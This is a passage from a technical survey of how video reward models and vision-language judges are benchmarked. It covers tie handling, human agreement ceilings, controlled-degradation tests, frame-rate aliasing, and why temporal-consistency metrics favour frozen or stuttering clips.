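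A fixed threshold for ties can cause even larger errors. He and colleagues counted two scores as tied if they differed by less than 5% of the evaluator's range, and report an accuracy of 16.79% for VideoScore v1.1 on VideoGen-RewardBench. Li, He and colleagues, who left ties out, report 57.4% for the same model. The first figure is so low apparently because VideoScore's scores never differed by as much as 5% of its range, so every pair counted as a tie. He and colleagues used a version of the benchmark with 25,234 pairs, and Li, He and colleagues count 20,997 pairs with a clear winner. The other 4,237 pairs are 16.79% of the total, so an evaluator that called every pair a tie would get exactly that accuracy.

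An evaluator's measured accuracy also depends on how ties are counted, meaning pairs where it gives both videos the same score but people prefer one. Tong and colleagues report a strict accuracy, which counts ties as wrong, and a tie-aware accuracy, which gives half a point for each. The small vision-language model InternVL2-2B has a strict accuracy of 5.93% and a tie-aware accuracy of 47.88%. Most of the published percentages are whole multiples of 1/118, so they seem to be based on about 118 pairs, although the test set has 1,085. If so, the model got 7 pairs right and 12 wrong, and tied on 99. Leaving out the ties would give an accuracy of 7 out of 19, or 37%.

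The rule for counting ties can also reorder a whole ranking. Li, He and colleagues scored nine reward models on the 8,000 pairs of IsoVRBench in two ways, once counting ties as wrong and once using only decided pairs, meaning those the evaluator did not tie.

| Reward model | Share of ties | Ties count as wrong | Rank | Decided pairs only | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 0% | 73.3% | 1 | 73.6% | 1 |
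| PickScore | 0% | 69.7% | 2 | 69.7% | 5 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex-9B | 2% | 68.4% | 3 | 69.8% | 4 |
| UnifiedReward-2.0-8B | 2% | 68.1% | 4 | 69.5% | 6 |
| VideoScore v1 | 7% | 66.2% | 5 | 70.3% | 3 |
| VideoScore v1.1 | 5% | 64.5% | 6 | 67.5% | 7 |
| VisionReward | 21% | 58.0% | 7 | 71.3% | 2 |
| VideoScore2 | 27% | 47.9% | 8 | 64.8% | 8 |
| LiFT | 61% | 19.5% | 9 | 50.7% | 9 |

VisionReward moves from seventh place to second. With half a point per tie it would get about 68.5% and come sixth.

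Coarse scores cause most of these ties. PickScore and VideoReward each produced about 15,000 different scores, while LiFT produced only ten and gave 40% of the clips the same score. If LiFT's scores for the two clips in a pair were independent, it would tie on 25.8% of pairs. It actually ties on 61.3%, because the two clips share a prompt and most of their content. Rollouts in a GRPO group also share a prompt, so a tie rate measured on unrelated videos will probably underestimate ties within a group.

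For training, it makes sense to report both accuracy on decided pairs and the share of ties. A tie between two rollouts wastes computation because it provides no training signal, but a wrong preference trains the generator toward the worse rollout. A single accuracy figure doesn't show which of these is more common.

### How far people agree

People also disagree with each other, which limits how well any evaluator can match them. Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026), in *WORLDJEN*, generated videos from 50 prompts with six generators and compared every pair of generators on every prompt, for a total of 750 pairs. Seven annotators cast 2,696 votes without knowing which generator had made which video, and they could not choose a tie. On average, two annotators agreed on 66.9% of the pairs they had both judged. One annotator, a co-author, judged all 750 pairs twice and made the same choice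 89.7% of the time, which suggests that most of the disagreement comes from differences between people rather than carelessness.

The 66.9% agreement between two people is a useful guide to the ceiling for an evaluator, but an evaluator could in principle exceed it. Suppose a share $q$ of people prefer the more popular video in a pair. Two people then agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, while an evaluator that always picks the more popular video matches a single vote with probability $q$. If $q$ is the same for every pair, 66.9% agreement implies that $q$ is about 0.79. If people are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the evaluator can do no better than 66.9%. The ceiling for predicting single votes in this study therefore lies between 67% and 79%. Inbasekar and colleagues fitted weights to some of the votes, and their VLM judge's scores then predicted 62.6% of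 the votes on other prompts.

The ceiling also depends on the videos. When Li, He and colleagues had people compare three versions of one generator that differed only in reward training, agreement between repeated rounds of judging was just 59.4%. The rollouts in a GRPO group also come from one generator, so agreement on them is probably closer to this figure. VideoGen-RewardBench gives only the final label for each pair, which isn't enough to tell how close 74% is to the ceiling.

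### Ratings and rankings

Some benchmarks have people rate single videos instead. The strictest measure is then the share of videos for which the evaluator's rounded score equals the human rating. Pearson (linear) correlation measures how closely the scores and ratings follow a straight line, regardless of differences in scale or starting point. On He and colleagues' test set, VideoReward matched 26.2% of ratings exactly, against 38.4% for VideoScore v1.1, but its linear correlation was higher, at 0.47 against 0.42.

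Correlation is the more relevant measure for GRPO, because the scale and offset of the evaluator's scores cancel out. But a correlation over a whole benchmark can be high just because the evaluator separates easy prompts from hard ones or good generators from bad ones. For training, the correlation needs to be computed among videos that one generator made for the same prompt.

The Spearman correlation compares rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between item $i$'s two ranks and there are $n$ items without ties,

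$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Papers often compute rank correlation over generators, which leaves very few items to rank. In the study by Inbasekar and colleagues, the VLM judge ranked the six generators exactly as people did, for a Spearman correlation of 1.000. In the human votes, two generators are strong, three are close together in the middle, and one is clearly weaker. An evaluator that sorted the generators into these tiers correctly but ordered them at random within each tier would get a perfect correlation one time in twelve, and never less than 0.71. Inbasekar and colleagues therefore interpret their result as agreement on tiers. When they ran the same judge on the same videos again, two of the middle generators swapped places, which lowered the correlation to 0.94.

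The judge does much better on generators than on individual votes because averaging over 50 prompts removes much of its error. GRPO compares individual videos within a group, so its rewards don't benefit from this averaging.

### Changing one property at a time

High agreement with people does not show what an evaluator responds to. Two independently generated videos differ in sharpness, content and movement, and often come from different generators. If the sharper video usually moves better too, an evaluator that detects only sharpness will still agree well with people's motion labels.

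IsoVRBench, which Li, He and colleagues published in October 2026, avoids this by pairing each original clip, called the anchor, with a version that is worse in a known respect. The correct answer follows from how the worse clip was made, so the pairs need no individual human labels. The benchmark has 8,000 pairs, 1,000 for each of eight interventions. The last column shows how often human raters agreed with the intended answer.

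| Intervention | How the worse clip differs from the anchor | Property tested | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Shuffle | Six segments in a different order | Motion | 100% |
| Frame Hold | Only 8 to 12 frames, each held until the next | Motion | 93% |
| Motion Re-gen | Same keyframes, with new motion between them | Motion | 100% |
| Attribute Edit | One attribute of the prompt changed before generation | Text alignment | 98% |
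| Reduced Steps | 8 denoising steps instead of 50 | Visual quality | 84% |
| Aligned Weak Gen | Smaller generator, starting from the same first frame | Overall | 98% |
| Weak Gen (5B) | Generator with 5 billion parameters | Overall | 98% |
| Weakest Gen (1.3B) | Generator with 1.3 billion parameters | Overall | 100% |

Li, He and colleagues set three conditions for a good intervention. The first, perceptibility, requires that people notice the change and prefer the anchor. Temporal Shuffle therefore uses the 1,000 anchors with the most motion, because reordering a nearly still clip changes almost nothing. To test perceptibility, raters compared 45 pairs for each intervention and eight control pairs that showed the same clip twice. They agreed with the intended answer on 347 of 360 pairs (96.4%) and recognised all 64 controls as ties.

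Confinement, the requirement that nothing else change, is harder to check because people's impression of one property affects their judgment of others. With Motion Re-gen, raters who watched whole videos preferred the anchor's visual quality in 17 of the 20 pairs on which they had a preference. When they saw single frames from the corresponding clips, they never preferred the anchor. In a larger check on frames from 45 clips, they judged 41 pairs equal and split three to one on the rest. The worse motion had evidently made the whole video look worse. The three interventions that swap the generator are not confined, by design, so that their pairs resemble those in ordinary preference benchmarks.

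To be plausible, the worse clip must look like something a generator might produce. Li, He and colleagues report no separate test of this condition, and a clip with five abrupt jumps is not a typical generator failure. An evaluator could miss such jumps and still detect the subtler motion faults that occur in practice, or it could detect the jumps and miss the subtler faults.

The best reward model, VideoReward, averages 73.3%, compared with 96.4% for people. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B, prompted as judges, get 70.1% and 69.3%. People nearly always agree on the answers here, so the gap between the models and people is more informative than a similar gap on a preference benchmark, where part of the error reflects differences in taste. The absolute figures depend on how severe the damage is, because stronger damage is easier to detect.

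Models with similar average scores can also differ widely on individual tests. PickScore and UnifiedReward-Flex-9B are 1.3 points apart overall, but PickScore is 14.0 points ahead on Motion Re-gen.

### What nine models can establish

Li, He and colleagues also asked whether existing benchmarks already show which evaluators are sensitive to frame order. They ranked the nine reward models by accuracy on Temporal Shuffle and compared this ranking with those from five published benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks contain human preferences between generated videos, and two test whether a model can match a video to the right caption.

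| Benchmark | What it tests | Spearman correlation with Temporal Shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench | Human preferences | −0.15 |
| VBench-2.0 | Human preferences | +0.09 |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | Human preferences | +0.15 |
| TempCompass | Captions | +0.28 |
| TemporalBench | Captions | +0.37 |

None of these correlations differs significantly from zero, but with nine models a correlation must reach about 0.7 to be significant. A rough 95% interval around the correlation of +0.37 runs from −0.4 to +0.8. The nine models are also not fully independent, because they include two versions of VideoScore and two UnifiedReward models. The data give no sign that the benchmarks predict sensitivity to frame order, but they can't rule out a fairly strong relationship.

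Results for individual models are firmer evidence. UnifiedReward-2.0-8B has the highest accuracy of the nine models on VideoGen-RewardBench, at 77.5%, but gets only 53.1% of decided pairs right on Temporal Shuffle. A team that chose the top model on that leaderboard would get one that is barely sensitive to frame order. Nine models can also be enough to show a relationship between benchmarks if it is very strong. GenAI-Bench and Weak Gen (5B) rank the nine in the same order, which would happen by chance once in 362,880 times.

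### Invariance, sensitivity and an audit before training

All eight interventions test sensitivity by making the video worse, which should lower the score. A test of invariance makes a change that should not matter, such as saving the file with slightly different compression, and checks that the score does not change. An evaluator needs to pass both kinds of test, since one that gave every video the same score would pass any test of invariance.

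Pairwise accuracy doesn't work for invariance, because there is no right winner. What matters is how much the scores move compared with the differences between rollouts. Let $\delta_i$ be the change in rollout $i$'s score. If $\delta_i$ is the same for the whole group, it cancels out in the advantages, so the quantity to measure is

$$\frac{\text{std}(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

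Suppose four rollouts score 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.76, and new compression settings change the scores by +0.03, −0.01, +0.02 and −0.04. The average change is zero, but the highest-scoring rollout drops to third place.

This ratio is enough for settings that the team controls and applies to every video. For properties the generator controls, such as brightness, the average change also matters because the generator can learn to exploit it.

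The simplest invariance test is to score the same videos twice. When Inbasekar and colleagues did this, the judge's score for one video on one quality dimension changed by an average of 0.44 points on a 1-to-5 scale. The generators' overall averages changed by at most 0.053, because most of this noise cancels out in averaging.

A team could audit an evaluator before training as follows:

1. Generate groups of rollouts with the settings planned for training, for example eight videos for each of 50 prompts.
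2. Score them all twice. Record the share of ties and compare the change between runs with the spread within groups. If the two are about equal, training will largely follow noise.
3. Make changes that should not matter, such as different compression or a reworded instruction to the judge, and compute the ratio above.
4. Make a damaged copy of each video for every property the reward is meant to protect. Have people compare 45 pairs and eight identical controls for each kind of damage, and drop any kind they can't see. Then measure how often the undamaged video scores higher, counting ties as wrong.
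5. Have three people compare about 200 pairs of undamaged rollouts, each pair from a single group. Report accuracy on decided pairs, the share of ties, and how often the three agree. At this size the margin of error is about seven points, enough to distinguish 60% from guessing but not from 65%.
6. Set the pass marks before looking at the results, and repeat the audit on new rollouts during training, because the generator will move away from the videos in the first test.

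## Frame rate: what changes when the judge sees more or fewer frames

Two frame rates matter when a judge scores a video. The output frame rate is the number of frames per second in the generated clip, usually between 16 and 30, and it determines how smooth the clip looks to a viewer. The judge sampling rate is the number of frames per second that the judge receives, often between 1 and 8. If a generator renders the same event at 16 and at 32 frames per second, a judge that samples two frames per second sees the same moments from both clips, so it cannot score the second higher for being smoother. Changing the sampling rate changes the judge's input even though the video stays the same.

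### How a stuttering clip passes for a smooth one

Take the 81-frame clip at 16 frames per second, number its frames 0 to 80, and suppose that a judge takes every eighth frame starting from frame 0. It receives frames 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 80, which is two per second. A hold-2 copy of the clip has the same length but keeps only every second frame and shows it twice. In general, position $k$ of a hold-N copy shows the original frame

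$$h_N(k)=N\lfloor k/N\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The table lists the original frames that the judge receives at its first five sampling positions.

| Version of the clip | Position 0 | Position 8 | Position 16 | Position 24 | Position 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
| Hold-2 | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
| Hold-3 | 0 | 6 | 15 | 24 | 30 |
| Hold-4 | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
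| Hold-8 | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |

The judge's input is identical for the original, hold-2 and hold-4, so a deterministic judge must give all three the same score. Even hold-8, which shows only two pictures per second, gets the same score as the smooth original. This is aliasing, in which sampling makes different signals indistinguishable.

The exact match depends on the sampling rule. A hold-N copy matches the original when N divides both the step between sampled frames and the position of the first one. If the judge started at frame 4 and still took every eighth frame, hold-2 and hold-4 would match the original but hold-8 would not. Many samplers instead spread a set number of frames evenly over the clip. Ten frames spread over positions 0 to 80 land, after rounding, on 0, 9, 18, 27, 36, 44, 53, 62, 71 and 80. Hold-4 changes six of these, but each replacement comes from at most three frames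 earlier, which is less than a fifth of a second. The judge would have to detect the stutter from slightly uneven steps between pictures more than half a second apart.

Aliasing can also hide faults that follow the generator's structure. Each of Wan's latent frames after the first covers four video frames (1 to 4, 5 to 8 and so on), so every eighth video frame after frame 0 is the last of its group. If a flicker affected only the first three frames of each group, this judge would never see it, and training on the judge's scores would not remove it.

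Sampling more often reduces the problem. At eight frames per second the step is two frames, and only hold-2 still matches the original exactly. But in several experiments, giving the judge more frames didn't reliably improve its scores.

### More frames than in training

The clearest case of extra frames doing harm is VideoScore2, a video reward model that He and colleagues trained at two frames per second. They then tested the trained model at 2, 4 and 8 frames per second on their benchmark of 500 held-out videos, which means 8, 16 or 32 frames for a four-second clip. As the frame rate rose, the share of human ratings that the model matched exactly fell from 44.35% to 43.09% and then 40.02%, and its linear correlation with the ratings fell from 0.604 to 0.537 and then 0.521. With 500 videos, the first small drop in accuracy could be chance, but the drop in correlation is harder to dismiss.

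He and colleagues argue that two frames per second capture most faults and that more frames add redundancy and noise. Another of their experiments suggests a different cause. They trained versions of the model at 2, 4 and 8 frames per second on a subset of about 17,000 examples, without the later reinforcement learning stage. Accuracy was 46.89%, 46.89% and 48.11%, and the correlation was 0.629, 0.645 and 0.607. The version trained at 8 frames per second did not do clearly worse, as it should have if extra frames were harmful in themselves.

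Both results fit better with a mismatch between training and use, in which the model learned to score short sequences of widely spaced frames and then received longer, denser ones. This would also explain why accuracy fell most on visual quality, from 50.1% to 41.7%, even though extra frames don't make any single picture harder to judge. The evidence is not conclusive, partly because He and colleagues don't say whether they tested each version at the frame rate used to train it. The test set also may have been small, since most of the percentages in the training experiment are multiples of 1/150, which suggests only about 150 videos.

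General vision-language models have not been trained for this task at a single sampling rate, and they behave differently. In *RoboJudge*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2026) had people rate 800 generated videos of robots and human hands handling objects. People scored each video from 1 to 5 on physical plausibility and on how well it carried out an instruction. GPT-5.5's overall correlation with these ratings was 0.620, 0.618 and 0.620 at 2, 4 and 8 frames per second. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B improved from 0.363 at 2 frames per second to 0.401 at 4, and did not improve further at 8.

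The table shows the separate correlations both papers report for physical plausibility, the kind of quality extra frames should most help a judge assess. VideoScore2's figures come from its own benchmark, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Judge | 2 frames per second | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore2 | 0.527 | 0.436 | 0.419 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.483 | 0.489 | 0.483 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.316 | 0.379 | 0.379 |

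None of the three improved between 4 and 8. Results were similar for a larger Qwen model on a larger dataset. *WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) collected about 6,000 human preferences between generated videos and compared Qwen3.5-27B's verdicts at about ten frames per clip and at four frames per second. With ties left out, the model agreed with people on 73.05% of pairs at ten frames per clip and 72.30% at four frames per second. When it scored videos one at a time, its rank correlation with human scores was slightly higher at four frames per second, at 0.644 compared with 0.626.

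A video reward model should therefore run at the frame rate it was trained on unless someone has tested it at another. For a general judge, four frames per second seems a reasonable default, and Ma and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both chose it. At that rate, the judge misses fast stutter. We can't tell whether this matters from how well the judge agrees with people on ordinary generated clips, because those clips may rarely stutter.

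### A judge that becomes more generous

A judge can score the same videos very differently depending on how many frames it sees. *LabInstruct* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight generators on 204 laboratory tasks, such as zeroing a scale or pipetting a liquid. Each generator made one clip per task from a first frame and a written instruction. Two vision-language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, judged every clip at 2, 4 and 8 frames per second by answering a checklist of about 16 questions, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 to 100. Four people answered the same checklists after watching the full clips.

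| Generator | Output frame rate | GPT-5.6 Sol at 2 / 4 / 8 | Gemini 3.7 Flash at 2 / 4 / 8 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 24 | 41.7 / 46.3 / 48.6 | 50.4 / 51.3 / 51.7 | 44.3 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 24 | 30.2 / 45.1 / 46.6 | 47.5 / 46.0 / 46.0 | 43.0 |
| Wan 3.0 | 30 | 24.9 / 44.4 / 48.9 | 60.5 / 60.1 / 61.1 | 37.3 |
| Wan 2.2 | 16 | 13.3 / 25.9 / 31.3 | 24.8 / 20.6 / 24.4 | 15.4 |
| Cosmos3 Super | 24 | 18.8 / 22.8 / 28.8 | 21.9 / 24.6 / 26.1 | 11.5 |
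| LingBot Video | 24 | 17.2 / 19.5 / 29.1 | 25.9 / 26.1 / 26.9 | 10.5 |
| Cosmos3 Nano | 24 | 13.9 / 19.4 / 25.2 | 17.5 / 17.5 / 18.8 | 5.8 |
| LTX 2.3 | 24 | 21.1 / 22.1 / 23.5 | 31.5 / 29.9 / 35.3 | 3.0 |
| Mean | | 22.6 / 30.7 / 35.2 | 35.0 / 34.5 / 36.3 | 21.4 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's mean score rises by more than half, while Gemini's hardly changes. The same three generators lead at every rate under both judges, so Fu and colleagues consider four frames per second sufficient. At eight frames per second, Wan 3.0 overtakes MiniMax H3 by 0.3 points under GPT-5.6 Sol, but a gap that small means little with one clip per task. When Fu and colleagues generated two more clips per task on 40 tasks and kept the best of the three, MiniMax H3 fell from first to third in the group.

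Below the top three, the changes are larger. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks Wan 2.2 last at two frames per second and fourth at four and eight, while LTX 2.3 falls from fourth to sixth and then to last. People also ranked Wan 2.2 fourth and LTX 2.3 last, so here the extra frames made the ranking more accurate. The Spearman correlation between GPT-5.6 Sol's ranking and the human one is 0.62 at two frames per second, 0.93 at four and 0.90 at eight. However, its mean score is closest to the human mean at two frames per second, where its ranking is least accurate.

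Gemini ranks LTX 2.3 fourth at every frame rate, and its correlation with the human ranking stays at about 0.6. This stability doesn't show that Gemini is accurate, either. A judge can be insensitive to the sampling rate because fewer frames already contain enough evidence or because it makes little use of the additional ones, and the sweep alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The scoring formula probably explains part of GPT-5.6 Sol's rise. The judge can answer "yes", "no" or "unjudgeable", and for most questions "unjudgeable" counts as a failure. Some questions are critical, and failing one of them halves a clip's score, while failing two reduces it to zero. Suppose a pipette touches the liquid for a fifth of a second and two critical questions concern that contact. At two frames per second, the judge may receive no frame showing it, in which case the clip scores zero.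 At eight, the judge receives at least one, and the same clip can get full marks. In *RoboJudge*, GPT-5.5 gave an overall rating from 1 to 5 instead. Its mean squared error stayed between 1.055 and 1.073 at all three frame rates, so there is no sign of a comparable shift. The models and videos differ, but the contrast suggests that a checklist with hard cut-offs amplifies small changes in what the judge can see.

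### Steady averages with a changing order

*WorldReasonBench* shows the opposite pattern. Its generators receive an image and must show what happens next, for example after someone pulls away a tablecloth. Qwen3.5-27B answers questions about each clip, and a second model checks the answers against the expected ones. For six commercial systems, the average share of correct answers was 34.9% at two frames per second, 37.2% at four and 37.6% at eight. These are the generators' scores, so the increase doesn't show that the judge became more accurate.

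The average moved by less than three points, but the systems' ranking changed considerably. The 12-second version of Sora 2 came second at two frames per second, last at four and fourth at eight. Seedance 2.0 led at the two lower rates, but the 8-second version of Sora 2 overtook it at eight, by 41.0% to 40.5%. Much of this reordering is probably noise, since most of the systems' confidence intervals overlap.

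In Wu and colleagues' breakdown by type of question, going from two to eight frames per second improved answers about the order of events by only 0.8 points, compared with 4.8 points for fine details and 5.9 for causes. These results don't support their conclusion that a higher rate mainly helps where the judge needs dense evidence about time. The order of events may already be clear at two frames per second, or the generators may get it wrong.

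The token counts also suggest that the highest frame rate changed more than the number of frames. A five-second clip took about 4,500 visual tokens at two frames per second (10 frames), 9,000 at four (20 frames) and 12,200 at eight (40 frames). That is 450 tokens per frame at the two lower rates but only 305 at the highest. Either the judge received frames with about a third less area, or it received fewer than 40 of them. An evaluator with a limit on total input can shrink frames to fit more of them, in which case a frame-rate sweep measures the combined effect of frame count and spatial detail.

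Scoring more frames per second adds substantial computation to training. If the clips were five seconds long, scoring the 128,000 videos of LongCat's training run would take about 0.6 billion visual tokens at two frames per second and 1.2 billion at four.

### Clip length, timestamps and playback speed

Sampling eight frames per clip gives 1.6 frames per second for a 5-second clip, one per second for an 8-second clip, and one every 1.5 seconds for a 12-second clip. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues had a judge compare pairs of clips using eight frames from each. It ranked the 8-second and 12-second versions of Sora 2 first and second among 11 systems, whereas people ranked them fifth and sixth.

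Wu and colleagues think that eight frames from a longer clip show more events, which the judge scores as better reasoning, and that the judge misses the smoother motion people reward in Seedance 2.0. This is plausible because a judge can't detect smoothness that falls between its frames. But the judge may score Sora 2's videos higher for some other reason. To confirm their explanation, they would have to run the same judge on the same clips with frames sampled at a constant rate.

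Comparisons between judges can have the same problem. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 eight frames per clip, Gemini 3.1 Flash one frame per second and the Qwen models about ten frames. Gemini agreed with people on 63.0% of pairs without ties, about ten points less than Qwen3.5-27B. On a five-second clip, Gemini would also have had about half as many frames as Qwen, but Wu and colleagues treat the gap in agreement as a difference between the models.

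To assess speed, a judge also needs the time between frames. Suppose someone relabels the 81-frame clip from 16 to 8 frames per second, so that it plays in slow motion and lasts twice as long. A judge that takes eight evenly spaced frames receives the same pictures as before. Unless the input also includes the clip's length or the time of each frame, the judge cannot detect the change, however capable it is. A judge that samples at two frames per second receives twice as many frames, with half as much movement between them. It could detect the slow motion, but only if it is given the interval or assumes one.

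The judge's written instructions often omit the interval between frames. In *RoboJudge*, the instruction for rating task completion describes the input as evenly sampled frames in temporal order, but gives neither the interval nor the clip's length. VideoScore2's instruction also omits both. Some models get timing information another way. Qwen2.5-VL, on which VideoScore2 builds, numbers its time positions by elapsed time, whereas the older Qwen2-VL behind VideoReward numbers them sequentially. With the older scheme, a slow walk sampled at two frames per second and a brisk walk sampled at four can produce nearly the same input.

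None of these experiments changed a clip's playback speed, so they don't show how well judges use timing information when they have it. A direct test would be to take clips that people find natural, relabel them to play at half and double speed, and score each version with and without a timestamp beside every frame. If the scores for the altered speeds fell only with timestamps, the judge could assess speed but needed the timestamps to do it. If they didn't fall in either case, adding timestamps to the reward would not help.

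### When a shift in score is harmless

Sampling more frames per second does not harm comparisons if it raises every clip's score equally. The ratio from the previous section, the spread of the score changes divided by the spread of the original scores, measures how far a judge departs from such a uniform increase. Across the eight generators in *LabInstruct*, going from two to eight frames per second gives a ratio of 0.71 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.12 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores rise unevenly, from 2.4 points for LTX 2.3 to 24.0 for Wan 3.0.

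If a team samples all clips at the same rate, with the same rule and the same judge, differences in rate can't cause differences in score. Mixing rates can reverse a comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol scores MiniMax H3 above Seedance 2.0 at both two and four frames per second, but a reader who compared MiniMax H3's score at two (41.7) in one paper with Seedance 2.0's score at four (45.1) in another would conclude the opposite.

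Mixed output frame rates can cause this error within a single experiment. Wan 2.2 generates 16 frames per second and Wan 3.0 generates 30, so a judge that takes every eighth frame receives 2 frames per second from Wan 2.2 and 3.75 from Wan 3.0. If the judge gives higher scores at higher frame rates, this favours Wan 3.0. Sampling by time avoids the difference, although at 4 or 8 frames per second the gaps between frames sampled from Wan 3.0 vary slightly, because 30 isn't divisible by either number.

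Measures of motion have a similar weakness. One of the simpler metrics tested by Ma and colleagues is the average distance that pixels move between consecutive frames. An object that moves 240 pixels per second moves 15 pixels per frame at 16 frames per second, but only 8 at 30. The metric therefore measures about half as much motion in the clip at 30 frames per second, unless it first resamples both clips to a common rate or divides the distance by the time between frames.

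A shift in scores can change how many generators pass a threshold even when it leaves their ranking intact. With a pass mark of 25 in *LabInstruct*, the number of generators that pass under GPT-5.6 Sol rises from two at 2 frames per second to four at 4 fps and seven at 8 fps. A team that filters training clips by a minimum score has to set that minimum again whenever it changes the sampling rate.

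Close comparisons are the most vulnerable to error, and GRPO consists mainly of these. The leading group looks so stable because Fu and colleagues averaged over 204 tasks. Within single tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol at four frames per second agreed with people on only 72.9% of the pairs of generators that both the model and people could separate. In *WorldReasonBench*, the pairwise judge was right on 89.1% of pairs when the human scores differed by more than 1.5 points on a five-point scale, but on only 47.5% when they differed by half a point or less. Rollouts from one generator for one prompt will often be that close, so a sampling rate that preserves the order of eight generators may still scramble the order of 16 rollouts.

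A team can measure this before training by scoring the same groups of rollouts at two frame rates and counting how many pairs change order. If many more pairs change order than between two runs at the same rate, the choice of rate partly determines what the generator will learn. The team can then have people compare the reversed pairs to decide which rate to use.

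## Held, frozen and reordered frames

A judge that samples frames sparsely can miss a stutter, but evaluators also misjudge motion when the frames they receive show the fault. Three research teams tested this with clips made entirely from the original video's frames but with the wrong timing, so an evaluator could identify the better version only from the timing.

### The motion ladder

In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied models that edit videos according to written instructions. An edit that changes a walking person's coat, for example, should keep the person walking. For each edited clip, they built a "motion ladder" of four versions of equal length: the original edit, a hold-2 copy, a hold-4 copy and a frozen clip that repeats the first frame. Their main test used 120 edits, 15 from each of eight editing models.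 The clips came from *VE-Bench*, a benchmark for which Sun, Liang and colleagues (2024) trimmed every source video to 32 frames.

The capture rate is the share of cases in which one of the three altered versions gets the highest score. Random scores would give a rate of 75%, because three of the four candidates are altered. Li, Gao and colleagues also compared the original with one altered version at a time, including three versions that are not on the ladder. One freezes the middle 40% of the clip, one adds four short freezes at random positions, and one slows the clip to a fifth of its speed by blending neighbouring frames. The last five columns show how often each evaluator scored the original higher.

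| Evaluator | Capture rate | Hold-2 | Frozen | Middle frozen | Short freezes | Slowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite reward | 97% | 6% | 1% | 11% | 12% | 34% |
| VideoScore-v1.1 | 80% | 58% | 50% | 40% | 48% | 74% |
| VideoReward, overall | 76% | 35% | 43% | 57% | 53% | 40% |
| VideoReward, motion-quality head | 98% | 11% | 7% | 57% | 69% | 11% |
| VideoReward, text-alignment head | 22% | – | – | – | – | – |

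With 120 clips, the margin of error around 75% is about eight points, so the capture rates of VideoScore-v1.1 and VideoReward's overall score are consistent with chance. VideoReward's motion-quality head and the composite of common editing-quality measures do far worse than chance, because their scores tend to rise when motion is lost.

VideoReward's overall score hardly changes when a clip is frozen, going from −1.54 to −1.51, because two of its heads move in opposite directions. The average motion score rises from −0.65 to −0.13, while the text-alignment score falls from −0.17 to −0.76. A team that saw only the overall score might conclude that VideoReward can't distinguish the two clips. Giving motion quality extra weight to protect movement would make the reward higher for frozen clips than for the originals.

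Li, Gao and colleagues recruited 25 human raters, who cast 500 votes on 100 pairs of clips. The raters watched each pair looping side by side and chose the clip that better carried out the editing instruction. They preferred the original to hold-2 in 96% of votes and to hold-4 in 98%, although the question didn't mention motion. These percentages exclude votes for "about the same", but hardly anyone can have chosen that answer, because the confidence intervals match the full 150 votes for each comparison. On the same pairs, VideoReward's motion-quality head agreed with the majority of raters in 20% of the hold-2 trials and 10% of the hold-4 trials.

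The general vision-language model claude-opus-4.8, used as a judge, detected only the frozen clips. It rated original, held and frozen versions of clips from another editing model, UniVideo, on a scale from 1 to 7. Its average scores were 5.29 for the originals, 5.38 for hold-2, 5.29 for hold-4 and 3.71 for the frozen clips. The frozen version scored lowest for every source video. Aliasing could explain why the judge missed the short holds.

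### Why consistency measures reward stillness

The composite reward has terms for how well the edited frames match the instruction and the source video, plus a term for temporal consistency. Such consistency terms are meant to catch flicker, a common fault in edited video. One of them, the warping error, relies on a network called RAFT that estimates how far each pixel has moved between neighbouring frames. The metric shifts one frame by these distances and measures how much it still differs from the other. Averaged over a clip of $T$ frames, this gives

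$$E=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} d(f_t,f_{t+1})$$

where $d$ is the remaining difference and a lower $E$ is better. Two identical frames have a difference of zero, so a frozen clip gets the best possible score however good the original is. On the ladder, the average warping error was 33.20 for the originals, 23.39 for hold-2, 16.08 for hold-4 and 0.03 for the frozen clips.

A stuttering clip also beats a smooth one because its identical frame pairs lower the average error by more than its jumps raise it. A 32-frame hold-2 copy has 31 pairs of neighbouring frames, of which 16 are identical and 15 are jumps that cover two steps of the original motion. If doubling the distance doubled the error, the average would be about 32, almost the same as for the original. The measured average of 23.39 implies an error of about 48 per jump, only 1.5 times that of a single step. In a hold-4 copy, each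 jump covers four steps but has only about 2.1 times the error of a single step.

One reason may be that flicker doesn't accumulate. If the colour of a wall varies at random from frame to frame, two frames four steps apart differ about as much as two adjacent frames. RAFT also corrects for part of the movement, however large it is. Any average over adjacent frames will favour a stuttering copy if the difference between frames grows more slowly than the time between them.

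The composite's other consistency measure has the same flaw. It compares neighbouring frames using features from DINO, an image-recognition network, and its average rose from 0.869 for the originals to 0.919, 0.950 and 1.000 at successive steps of the ladder. Both measures had a capture rate of 100% when used alone. DINO consistency also gave the slowed clips the higher score in 97.5% of cases, so a generator could raise its score with smooth slow motion and no visible stutter.

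Without the temporal term, the composite's capture rate fell from 97% to 62% on the VE-Bench edits and from 100% to 83% on the UniVideo edits. Deleting the term removes most of the preference for stillness, but the two remaining measures, both of appearance, change little along the ladder and cannot prevent a loss of motion.

### Longer holds and shuffled segments

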